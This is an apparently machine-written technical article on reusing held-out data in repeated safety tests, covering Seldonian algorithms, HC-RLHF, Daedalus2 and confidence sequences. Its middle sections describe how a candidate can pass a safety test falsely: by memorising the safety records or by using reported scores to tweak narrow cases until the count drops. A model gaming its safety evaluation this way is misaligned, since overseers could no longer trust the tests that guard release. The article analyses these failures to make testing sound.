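# Reusing held-out data across repeated safety tests: confidence sequences and the reusable holdout

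## Why a safety test is normally used only once

Machine-learning algorithms search data for a solution, which may be a model that makes predictions, a policy that chooses actions, or an update to a system already in service. Some of these algorithms then test the solution on held-out data, which the search did not use, and release it only if the test gives strong evidence that harm stays below a limit set by the user. The test comes with a numerical guarantee, for example that the algorithm releases an unsafe solution at most 5% of the time.

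That guarantee covers only one test. A team whose solution fails usually changes it and tests again, often on the same records, because good safety records are expensive to collect. The true error probability can then be anywhere from slightly above 5% to nearly 100%, depending on how many times the team tests and what it learned from the earlier tests.

### The Seldonian design

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave algorithms of this kind a general definition. They call them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

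Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns from those data. The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The user chooses both g and δ, the tolerated probability of an unacceptable result.

Only the data set D is random in the formula. A particular solution is either acceptable or not, so the 95% in a typical guarantee describes the algorithm rather than any one solution. If we drew many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unacceptable solution.

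The usual way to meet the constraint has three steps. The algorithm first splits its data into two parts, which UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls candidate data and safety data. It then uses the candidate data to pick one solution, the candidate. Finally, it runs the safety test, which uses the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

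The guarantee holds however the candidate was found, provided that the safety data played no part in the search. The search method still matters a great deal for usefulness, because a careless search yields candidates that fail the test. Candidate selection therefore includes a forecast of the safety test, made from the candidate data. This forecast tends to be too optimistic, because the search has already favoured solutions that happen to look good on those data. To compensate, the tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval, a fix it calls a hack. There is also no settled rule for how to split the data. The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses 80% of the data for the safety test, while the code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 60% and describes the choice as arbitrary.

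NSF counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the constraint but be useless. Designers therefore try to make NSF rare. It suits cases where an older solution can stay in use. In one such case from the paper, an algorithm adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes and keeps the existing dosing policy unless it has strong evidence that a new one will not cause more low blood sugar. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that caused more low blood sugar, whereas a comparable algorithm without the test often did.

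An NSF may occur because no acceptable solution exists or because there were too few data to confirm one, but the result alone doesn't show which. Thomas and colleagues list explaining an NSF among their open problems. The obvious response to an NSF is to try again.

### The same design in language models

Later papers have applied the design in other settings. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses it for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the standard method of training a chatbot on human preferences. The resulting algorithm, HC-RLHF, uses human comparisons of answers to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The language model then learns to maximise reward under a deliberately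 pessimistic limit on cost. Finally, the algorithm runs a safety test on prompts held back from training. If the upper bound on the average cost is too high, it returns NSF, and the developer can fall back on the base model.

The team tested HC-RLHF on three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran 30 trials with the smallest model and δ at 0.1, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, and none returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee but supports it only weakly, because even if the trials were fully independent, 30 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%. A second experiment used 72,000 training samples and reserved 4,000 more for the safety test. In single runs at the two strictest of five cost limits, an earlier method without a safety test produced unsafe models, while HC-RLHF did not.

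The guarantee covers the score of a learned cost model, which stands in for harm, and it assumes that users' prompts after release resemble those in the test. More important for the question of retries, every candidate in the 30 trials passed, so nobody had to decide what to do after an NSF. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. The test only accepts or rejects a candidate, and after a rejection the developer has to submit a different one.

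### One test on 1,000 records

For example, a developer might hold 1,000 safety records, each a case on which a candidate either causes harm or does not. The candidate's true harm rate, over all the cases it will meet in service, must stay below 10%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of releasing a candidate that breaks this limit, so δ is 0.05.

The observed harm rate on the 1,000 records will differ from the true one by luck. An upper confidence bound allows for this. It is a rule that turns a sample into a number, built so that the number lies at or above the true rate for at least 95% of the samples one might draw. The simplest such rule comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent records, each scored between 0 and 1, the probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most

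exp(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin that the developer must add to the observed rate:

t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.0387. The candidate passes if its observed harm rate plus 3.87 percentage points is below 10%, which allows at most 61 harmful records out of 1,000.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the records are independent and the score is bounded, which makes it conservative. A candidate with a true harm rate of exactly 10% would show the 61 or fewer harmful records needed to pass less than once in 100,000 samples, far below the permitted 5%. Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, would pass a candidate with up to 85 harmful records, and its actual error at a true rate of 10% is about 6%, slightly over the limit. Thomas and colleagues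 call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian and consider them the practical choice when data are short. The figures below use Hoeffding's bound because its guarantee is exact and its formula is easy to follow. They are upper limits on the error, and the real error will often be lower.

### More tests, more chances to err

Suppose the first candidate fails and the developer submits another. Each submission of one candidate to one safety test is an attempt. The most obvious problem with several attempts is that each is another chance for an unsafe candidate to pass by luck.

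By the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If each of k tests errs with probability at most δ, the chance of at least one error is therefore at most kδ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), an early paper in the Seldonian line, considers two policies tested on the same data, where the probability of an error can reach 2δ. Its method avoids this by setting aside data for a single safety test of one candidate.

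In the example, the upper bound on the probability of at least one error is 10% for two attempts and 100% for twenty or more, at which point it guarantees nothing. If each test uses its own independent records and errs exactly 5% of the time, the actual probability for twenty attempts on unsafe candidates is 64%, so the bound is not extremely loose.

The standard fix is to make each test stricter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 guide to running experiments, describes the simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, in which an experimenter making five comparisons runs each at δ/5. Hoeffding's margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. For ten attempts, the developer would run each test at 0.005. The margin would grow from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and a candidate could show at most 48 harmful records instead of 61. For a hundred attempts,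 the limit would be 38.

### Candidates shaped by the test data

The correction works only if each test, taken alone, keeps its own error rate. A candidate that stores a copy of all 1,000 safety records can badly violate this condition. Suppose it responds harmlessly when given one of those records but causes harm half the time on any other input. Its observed harm rate on the safety data is zero and the upper bound is 3.9%, so it passes easily even though its true harm rate is about 50%.

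A Bonferroni correction would change nothing here because only one test took place. The mistake was using Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a candidate fixed before the records are drawn, when the records had determined the candidate. A candidate's dependence on the data that will test it is called adaptive dependence.

Such a candidate can arise unintentionally, because an algorithm that searches for low measured harm will find solutions whose measured harm is low by chance. Thomas and colleagues describe this effect in algorithms that penalise discrimination during training. On a small data set, these algorithms may select a solution that shows no discrimination in the sample but a great deal on new data. The same thing happens on the candidate data in the Seldonian design, but it is harmless there because the solution fails the safety test and the algorithm returns NSF. If the search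 also uses the safety data, the safety test is no longer an independent check.

The union bound can in principle cover adaptive dependence too, but then k must include every candidate that the data could have led the developer to submit, including those never tested. With 1,000 records, the margin exceeds 10 points once k exceeds about 24 million, and then even a candidate with no harmful records fails. A learner that can choose between two responses for each of 1,000 kinds of case can produce 2^1000 different candidates, which raises the margin to 59 points.

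### Four kinds of retry

How a second attempt affects the guarantee depends on what has changed since the first and what the developer has been able to learn.

**The same candidate with more data.** Suppose the candidate caused harm on 70 of the 1,000 records. Its upper bound is 10.9%, so it fails. The developer collects another 1,000 records and the rate stays at 7%. The margin shrinks to 2.7 points, which lowers the bound to 9.7%, and the candidate would pass. Collecting more data is often sensible when an NSF came from too little data. The candidate does not depend on the records, so adaptive dependence does not arise. The danger is that the developer tests repeatedly and stops at the first pass, which amounts to running many tests at 5% each. Confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that are all valid simultaneously, address this problem.

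Suppose the developer tests a new candidate on the same data, knowing only that the last one failed. If testing stops at the first pass, the third candidate can depend on the safety data only through the fact that two candidates failed. The developer could therefore have listed all the candidates beforehand, in the order they would be tested. The safety data determine only how far down the list testing goes, so a union bound over the list is valid, and the ten-attempt figure of 48 harmful records applies. The bound stops being valid as soon as somebody looks at the failed cases to see what went wrong.

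**A developer may test a new candidate on the same data after seeing the earlier scores.** An exact score is one of about a thousand possible numbers, and each could lead to a different next candidate. There are then about a thousand possible second candidates, a million third ones and a billion fourth ones, so the union bound is useless by the fourth attempt. A learner could exploit the scores by altering its response to one narrow type of case, resubmitting, and keeping the change only if the count of harmful records falls. A candidate that starts with 100 harmful records needs 39 such improvements to pass, and if each type of case is rare in service, the true harm rate will hardly have changed. The reusable holdout adds random noise to the reported scores to counter this problem.

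Testing a new candidate on old and new data together can let a harmful candidate pass, even though the new data were drawn after it was fixed. Misleadingly good results on the old data can offset bad results on the new. Suppose a candidate with a true harm rate of 12% has become fitted to the first 1,000 records and shows no harm on them. On 1,000 fresh records it causes harm about 120 times, and it would clearly fail a test on those alone. On the pooled 2,000 records its observed harm rate is 6%, with an upper bound of 8.7%, so it passes.

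Some published algorithms pool data after a failed test. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes Daedalus, a procedure that improves a recommendation policy in rounds. Each round adds four fifths of the newly collected user histories to the test set, which is emptied only when the procedure accepts a new policy, so after a failure the old histories count again in the next test. The dependence is much weaker than in the example above because the search for the next policy uses separate training data. A second version, Daedalus2, reuses safety data and accepts the bias this introduces.

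### Which error the user wants to limit

When there is more than one attempt, "at most 5%" can refer to either the per-attempt error or the family-wise error. The per-attempt error is the probability that a given test passes an unsafe candidate. The family-wise error is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate passes in the whole run.

Limiting the per-attempt error may be enough where a bad release does limited damage and is soon replaced. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh note that companies commonly retrain the policies that select advertisements every day. At 5% per attempt, a daily test could let through as many as 18 bad policies a year on average, which a business might accept because each would be replaced within a day or so. The same rate would be hard to defend for insulin dosing, or for any system where a single unsafe release does lasting harm. Those systems should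 limit the family-wise error instead. To do this, the user fixes a total, called the error budget, and divides it among the attempts.

The gap between the two is widest when a run continues until something passes. Suppose that every candidate the learner can produce is unsafe, and that each test uses fresh data and wrongly passes a candidate exactly 5% of the time. The per-attempt guarantee holds at every step, but the run still ends in an unsafe release, after 20 attempts on average. Because NSF counts as a safe outcome, each correct refusal counts as a success, even though the only solution released to the public is harmful.

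Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2019 that if their algorithm is run k times, the probability of an error is at most δ on each run and at most kδ (or 1, if that is smaller) across all of them. They also describe a stricter design that would keep the overall probability at or below δ however many times the algorithm is run, and they suggest using confidence sequences to build it. They leave open how such an algorithm should reuse its candidate data and safety data from one run to the next.

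## Daedalus2: reusing safety data and accepting a bias

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes Daedalus and Daedalus2, two versions of an algorithm that tries again after a failed test. It was published four years before the general Seldonian definition. Daedalus2 never clears its safety data, although its designers knew that this made the guarantee inexact.

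Both are reinforcement-learning algorithms, which improve a policy by trial and reward. A trajectory is the record of one run of a policy from start to finish, for example all of one customer's visits to a website. Its return is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is unsafe if its average return falls below a limit set by the user, so the safety test computes a lower bound on return, whereas the earlier examples used an upper bound on harm.

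### Testing a policy that has never run

The safety data come from policies already in service, while the candidate has never run. Importance sampling bridges the gap by reweighting the old trajectories. It multiplies each return by a weight, which is a product with one factor for every step:

weight = (probability that the candidate takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy took it), multiplied over all steps.

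Suppose the old policy chose some action 40% of the time and the candidate would choose it 70% of the time. A one-step trajectory with that action gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and one with the only other action gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average return, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take.

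The drawback is that the weights vary widely. After ten such steps the weight can be as high as 269 or as low as 0.001, so a few trajectories may dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing a lower bound from such data. One is a concentration inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's bound that caps extreme values and makes no false assumptions. The other two are only approximately valid: Student's t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times. In a simulation with similarly lopsided data and a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality produced no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate approached 5% as the samples grew, and the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout.

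### Daedalus, round by round

Daedalus keeps a list of approved policies, which at first holds only the policy already in use. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the approved policy with the best predicted return and collect a fixed number of trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search the training set for one candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
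4. Test that candidate on the whole test set at level δ.
5. If it passes, and its predicted return beats that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise change nothing.

With 100 trajectories a round, the first test uses 80. If the candidate fails, the second test uses 160, including the 80 from the first. The training set only grows.

### What the guarantee covers

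Thomas and colleagues state that in each round the probability of approving an unsafe policy is at most δ. Over k rounds, the probability of at least one such approval is at most min{1, kδ}, which is 50% for ten rounds at δ = 5%. The published paper misprints this limit as min{1, 2δ}. Thomas corrected it in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017), and the correct form had already appeared in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Because the rounds share training data, he left open whether the slightly lower limit for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)^k (40% in this example), also holds. Since the limit grows with the number of rounds, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* offers no fixed limit for a system that keeps running. *SGM* (2025), a proposal for controlling risk in self-modifying agents, cautions against presenting repeated guarantees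 of this kind as a lifetime guarantee.

Even the limit of δ for a single round depends on how Daedalus treats old data. According to the 2015 paper, Daedalus avoids testing a candidate on data that influenced its selection. This is clearly true after an approval, because the test set is then empty. But the old trajectories stay in the test set after a failure, and the paper gives no separate argument for that case.

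The guarantee holds until the first approval. After a failure, the same policy keeps collecting data, and the search for the next candidate uses only the training set. The list of candidates in an unbroken run of failures therefore does not depend on the test data, and the union bound limits the probability of any error in a run of k tests to at most kδ.

After the first round, the stated error limit of δ per round is not proved for Daedalus as written, and neither is the total of kδ built on it. The second test depends on the first round's result. After a failure, Daedalus tests one candidate on old and new data together, and after an approval it tests a different candidate on new data alone. Either test may err with probability δ, and they may err on different data sets, so the provable limit is 2δ for the second round and, by the same reasoning, 3δ for the third. The real excess over δ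 is probably small. The error would come near these limits only if the rare data sets on which a good candidate fails also made a bad successor look safe, but successive candidates usually resemble each other, so data that count against one tend to count against the next.

Emptying the test set after every test would close the gap, but it would use up a lot of data. Dejavu, a recent method described in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), also keeps its data after a refusal. Unlike Daedalus, it divides a fixed error budget across all its tests.

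### What Daedalus2 changes

Daedalus2 drops the instruction to empty the test set, so every test uses all the test trajectories collected since the start. It also uses both training and test data to predict which approved policy will perform best.

Thomas and colleagues drew a diagram of the dependence this creates. The first test set determines whether the first candidate passes, which determines the policy that runs next and produces the next batch of training data. Daedalus2 uses that batch to help choose the second candidate, then tests the candidate on the first and second test sets together. The second candidate is therefore tested partly on data that influenced its selection. Thomas and colleagues compare this to forming a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then testing it on the same data. The weighted returns may no longer be unbiased estimates of the candidate's true return.

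They still recommend Daedalus2, partly because so little information from the test set reaches later candidates. Thomas notes in the dissertation that the test set affects them through a yes-or-no result, which changes only the policy that collects the next data. When he chose a policy using the full data set and tested it on the same data, the error rates were much too high.

In the worst case, a yes-or-no result allows two possible second candidates, one for each outcome, so the error in the second round is at most 2δ, the same limit as for Daedalus. In the third round there are four possible records of passes and failures, so the limit is 4δ. It doubles every round, so with δ at 5% it reaches 80% in the fifth round and guarantees nothing from the sixth. This calculation leaves out the second change, the use of test data to rank approved policies, which lets a little more information through.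 Calling the bias "small" is therefore a judgement about how learners normally behave, and the paper gives no bound to support it. The paper does note that Daedalus2 with the concentration inequality is fully safe until it first changes the policy, since until then the original policy has collected all the data.

The second reason is that reusing data makes the test sets larger. In the running example, a developer who collects 1,000 new safety records in each of five rounds and keeps them all has 5,000 for the fifth test. Hoeffding's margin falls from 3.9 to 1.7 percentage points, so a candidate could pass with an observed harm rate of 8.2%, compared with 6.1% if it were tested on only the latest 1,000 records. The paper's claim that Daedalus always tests on a single batch somewhat overstates this advantage, because Daedalus also accumulates data for as long as its candidates fail.

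Finally, Thomas and colleagues expect the caution built into the concentration inequality to far outweigh the bias. Their simulation supports this for that bound, which produced no errors. It doesn't support the same claim for the bootstrap, whose error rate was already about 5% without any reuse. When Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials, the rate was slightly above 5%. Yet practitioners would be most tempted to use the bootstrap, because it needs the least data and performed best in the experiments.

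### The observed error rates

Thomas and colleagues ran Daedalus2 on three problems, with δ at 0.05 and the limit set to the estimated return of the initial policy. The problems were a four-by-four gridworld, in which an agent looks for the shortest route between opposite corners; Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill; and choosing advertisements for visitors to a company's website. Theocharous and colleagues explain that the advertising experiment used a simulator trained on real visits instead of live visitors. The team combined each of the three bounds with two ways of searching for candidates, and averaged the results over 100 runs for the gridworld and for Mountain Car and 10 for the advertisements.

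The algorithm found improvements quickly, in some cases after only 50 trajectories. No version approved an unsafe policy in the gridworld or the advertising problem. In Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every version, under the permitted 5%.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they look. If none of 10 independent runs contains an error, the true error rate per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 error-free runs, it could be as high as 3%. The published Mountain Car curves cover 900 trajectories in batches of 50, which makes 18 tests per run. If the 0.6% error rate is a share of tests, up to 11% of runs could have included an unsafe approval. A user who wants to limit the family-wise error would need to know the share of runs.

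The experiments also do not isolate the effect of reuse, because the team ran only Daedalus2, without Daedalus for comparison. In addition, a test can wrongly accept a candidate only if the search proposes a bad one. In the gridworld, for example, the initial policy was deliberately chosen to leave room for improvement, so a competent search would mostly have proposed better policies. The low error rates may therefore be partly due to the search.

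Two later algorithms reuse test data in the same way. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, run several approved policies side by side and never clear the test set. They report errors "well below the 5% threshold" on the gridworld, Mountain Car and a third standard exercise, but give no figures. Their test also differs in that it checks several candidates at once and limits the expected share of wrong approvals among those that pass. Two of the three problems are close to the original ones, so the study adds little evidence about how the method would perform on other kinds of problems.

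Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), including Thomas, present SPIN, an algorithm for environments that change over time, in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. They write that each test should ideally use data that no earlier test has used, but they accept the "subtle source of error" that reuse introduces in order to get tighter intervals. They tested SPIN in a simulated recommender system with a 5% target for unsafe updates, splitting the data equally between training and testing. SPIN made no unsafe updates when users' interests stayed fixed. When interests drifted, at three increasing speeds, the rates of unsafe updates were 4.7%, 6.4% and 6.6%. The rate for a comparison algorithm that ignored the drift reached 19.8%.

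Chandak and colleagues conclude that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a fixed environment. That is a fair reading, and the good result without drift suggests that reuse alone did little harm in that case. But the rates above 5% have at least two possible causes, reuse and a bootstrap that is only approximately valid, and the experiment cannot separate them. The results also lacked the margin of safety seen in 2015.

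In all these studies, the search for candidates used training data and did not reward candidates for exploiting chance features of the test set. That setup is reasonable for modelling an automated learner whose designers have kept the two sets apart, but not for modelling a developer who uses each verdict to adjust the next submission. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) addresses the danger of such adjustments in medical software, and its simulated developers do exploit the test.

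## Confidence sequences: testing one candidate repeatedly as data arrive

The simplest kind of retry keeps the same candidate and adds data, as with the candidate that narrowly failed with 70 harmful records out of 1,000. The difficulty is the number of looks, or times the developer computes the bound and may decide to stop.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary bound

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured this effect in a simulation. In their setting, the developer of a language model declares, before training an update, which inputs it may affect. The paper calls these inputs the declared change envelope, and any decision that changes outside it counts as leakage. The developer wants to certify that leakage affects at most 2% of the inputs outside the envelope, with at most a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks more. This is statistically the same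 problem as bounding harm, because each record is a yes or a no and the true rate must be below a limit.

The simulation produced 2,000 streams of 20,000 records for each of several true leakage rates. One method was the Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities and errs at most 5% of the time at any sample size chosen in advance. When the true rate was exactly 2%, a simulated developer who computed the bound once, at the end, certified 4.4% of the updates, within the 5% limit. When the developer instead recomputed the bound every five records and stopped at the first success, 33.2% were certified.

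An update with 2.5% leakage never passed when tested once, at 20,000 records, but it passed in 5.9% of runs when tested repeatedly. Half of these false certificates came within the first 240 records, when the bound is computed from so few records that a short lucky streak is enough to pass.

Checking every five records amounts to 4,000 looks, which would make an error practically certain if the looks were independent. The error rate was only 33% because each look shares nearly all its data with the one before, but it would have kept rising in a longer simulation. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n independent records repeatedly strays from the true value by about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors. That quantity grows extremely slowly but has no maximum, whereas an ordinary 95% upper bound allows for about 1.6 standard errors at every sample size. A candidate whose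 true rate is exactly at the limit is therefore certain to pass eventually if the developer never stops looking.

### "For each n" and "for all n at once"

Let p be the candidate's true harm rate and U(n) the upper bound after n records. An ordinary bound satisfies

for each n: Pr(p ≤ U(n)) ≥ 1 − δ.

A confidence sequence satisfies a stronger condition:

Pr(p ≤ U(n) for all n at once) ≥ 1 − δ.

The two lines differ only in the position of "all n", but the consequences are large. Suppose 100 developers each test a separate candidate on a separate stream of records. With ordinary bounds, up to about five of them may have a wrong bound on any given day, but not necessarily the same five each day. The number who have been wrong at least once keeps growing, and each of them could have stopped on a day when their bound was wrong. With confidence sequences, only about five of the 100 would ever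 have a wrong bound, however long they all continued.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) proves that the stronger condition is equivalent to validity at every stopping time, including one the developer picks after seeing the results. The developer may stop for any reason, such as the candidate passing or the money running out. They may also keep testing after a failure, which an ordinary test does not allow.

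Howard and colleagues trace confidence sequences back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. Later names for them include repeated, always-valid and anytime confidence intervals. Much of the recent interest comes from technology companies, which run large online experiments and watch the results as they come in.

### Betting that a candidate is safe

The standard way to build a confidence sequence is easiest to follow as a gambling game. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed this approach for any score between two known limits. Below is a simple version for yes-or-no records. Usama and Qadir use a test of the same form.

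A sceptic maintains that the candidate is unsafe, with a harm rate of at least 10%. A bettor with a starting wealth of 1 bets against the sceptic on one record after another. Suppose the bettor thinks the rate is nearer 7%. The following odds are then fair by the sceptic's own account:

- If the record is harmless, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.93/0.90, a gain of about 3.3%.
- If the record is harmful, it is multiplied by 0.07/0.10, a loss of 30%.

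If the true harm rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × (0.93/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. At 12%, for example, the expected multiplier is about 0.993. So for every unsafe candidate, the bettor's expected wealth after the next record is at most their current wealth. Their wealth also never falls below zero, which makes it a nonnegative supermartingale.

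The bettor can get rich only if the sceptic is wrong or the records are unusually lucky. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the luck. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1,

Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To see why the inequality holds, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20, which is 1/δ for δ = 0.05. No quitting rule can raise the expected wealth above the initial 1. If P is the probability of ever reaching 20, the bettor ends with at least 20 with probability P and at least zero otherwise, so the expected wealth is at least 20P. Hence 20P cannot exceed 1, and P is at most 5%. Because the 5% limit applies to ever reaching 20, the developer can check the wealth after every record and release the candidate as soon as it reaches 20.

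Wealth in a game of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 no matter when testing stops. The wealth is also a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the records are at a harm rate of 7% with how probable they are at 10%. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) uses the same argument for a single look at a fixed sample. The ratio's expected value is again at most 1, and Markov's inequality, the one-look counterpart of Ville's, gives the error limit.

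### Hedging across several bets

With 70 harmful records in 1,000, the bettor who chose 7% ends with wealth of about 251, more than the 20 needed. The test would be invalid if the bettor had picked 7% after seeing the data. A bettor who had guessed 5% in advance would have ended with less than 6.

The remedy is to divide the initial stake among several guesses, let each part grow or shrink separately, and add up the results. The total is still a nonnegative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Howard and colleagues call this the method of mixtures and describe it as one of the most widely studied ways to construct such bounds.

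Usama and Qadir put half the stake on a rate of zero and divide the other half equally among nine rates, from a tenth to nine tenths of the limit, or 1% to 9% when the limit is 10%. The first of the 70 harmful records wipes out the half staked on zero, but the total still comes to about 28, and the candidate passes. With 71, the total would be about 19, and the candidate would have to wait for more data.

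In the simulation with a 2% limit, this mixed bet certified 3.3% of the updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit. The Clopper-Pearson bound, also checked every five records, had certified 33.2%. The mixed bet needs 172 records to certify an update that does not leak at all. Usama and Qadir prove that any valid sequential method must use about 149 on average in that case, which is also what a single planned look would take. For an update that leaks at half the permitted rate, the mixed bet needed a median of 1,070 records. The repeatedly checked Clopper-Pearson bound took only 390, but only because its error rate was inflated.

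The test certifies only the limit named in advance. Usama and Qadir published a fingerprint of each declared envelope before training, but the fingerprint did not include the limit. They therefore divided the permitted error by 16 to cover the four limits and four candidates they might have chosen.

### From bets to an upper bound

To get an interval, one plays a separate betting game against every possible harm rate p. A value of p is refuted when the bettor against it reaches a wealth of 1/δ, and the confidence sequence after n records consists of all the values not yet refuted. One of the games is against the true rate, and by Ville's inequality the probability that its bettor ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The sequence therefore contains the true rate at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer need not name a limit beforehand, because the sequence covers every possible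 limit at once.

A different kind of bet leads to a formula that can be worked by hand. Let H be the number of harmful records among the first n. For a bet of size λ, define the wealth in the game against p as

exp(λ(np − H) − λ²n/8).

The term np − H is the number of harmful records by which the sample falls short of what p predicts. The subtracted term compensates for luck. The calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that it is large enough for any score between 0 and 1, so this wealth is also a nonnegative supermartingale. Requiring it to stay below 1/δ and solving for p gives the upper bound

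H/n + ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

For the running example, the best bet size at n = 1,000 is about 0.155. The last two terms then add up to 0.0387, which is exactly Hoeffding's margin for a single look. Being allowed to look at other times therefore doesn't widen the margin at the planned sample size. At larger sample sizes, the margin is wider than Hoeffding's, because λ/8 stays at 1.9 percentage points however much data arrives.

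A mixture over bet sizes removes this floor. Howard and colleagues weight the bets by a bell curve, which leads to what they call the normal mixture bound. Its one-sided version, for a developer who needs only an upper limit on harm, has a margin very close to

(1/n) × √[(n/4 + ρ) × ln((n/4 + ρ)/(4δ²ρ))].

The constant ρ determines the sample size at which the bound is tightest, and the developer must choose it before looking at the data. For δ = 0.05 and a planned size of 1,000, the best value is about 37.7. Then n/4 + ρ is 287.7, the logarithm is 6.64, and the square root of their product is 43.7. Dividing by 1,000 gives a margin of 0.0437, compared with 0.0387 for a single look. The exact bound is about 0.1% larger, which changes none of the figures here. A candidate is now allowed at most 56 harmful records out of 1,000, five fewer than with a single look.

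The table gives the margins in percentage points at other sample sizes, with both sequences tuned to 1,000 records.

| Safety records | Hoeffding, one planned look | Sequence with one bet size | Normal mixture sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The single bet size gives the narrower sequence up to about 3,000 records, and the mixture gives the narrower one after that. A candidate whose observed rate stays at 7% passes once the margin shrinks to 3 points. That takes about 1,660 records with one look planned in advance, about 1,820 with the single bet size and about 2,200 with the mixture. At 2,000 records the mixture's upper bound is 10.1%, so the candidate needs slightly more data to pass, although a careless second use of Hoeffding's bound would already pass it at 9.7%.

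A developer who plans only two looks does not need a confidence sequence. Splitting the 5% error probability equally between them gives a Hoeffding margin of 4.3 points at 1,000 records, slightly narrower than the mixture's. With three planned looks, the Hoeffding margin grows to 4.5 points and the mixture's is narrower. If the number of looks is unknown, the developer cannot split the 5% equally among them.

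The tuning does not have to be precise. For two-sided 95% bounds, Howard and colleagues find that the normalised width rises only from about 3.0 at the planned sample size to 3.6 at a hundred times that size. They recommend choosing a planned size on the low side, because the bound loosens slowly beyond it. They also built a mixture whose bound stayed at most twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

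### Why the choice of bet matters

The mixed bet on yes-or-no records passed the candidate with 70 harmful records, whereas the normal mixture allows only 56 and a single Hoeffding look allows 61. A method that permits unlimited looks can thus be more lenient than one that permits a single look, because the two allow for different amounts of chance variation. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, Hoeffding's interval uses the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4, the variance for a candidate that causes harm half the time. At a harm rate of 10% the variance is only 0.09, and a bettor whose odds are fair at that rate takes full advantage of the smaller variance.

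The same slack would partly protect a developer who checked Hoeffding's ordinary bound repeatedly, because an unsafe candidate so rarely passes it. But the slack also causes the developer to reject good candidates, and the formula doesn't guarantee this protection.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the advantage to scores that are not just yes or no, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. The bettor adjusts the size of each bet to the mean and variance of the records seen so far. Ville's inequality allows this because each bet is still fixed before the next record appears. One of their methods, the hedged capital process, divides the stake between bets that the true mean is higher than the value being tested and bets that it is lower. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) compares this process to wealth accumulating in a game.

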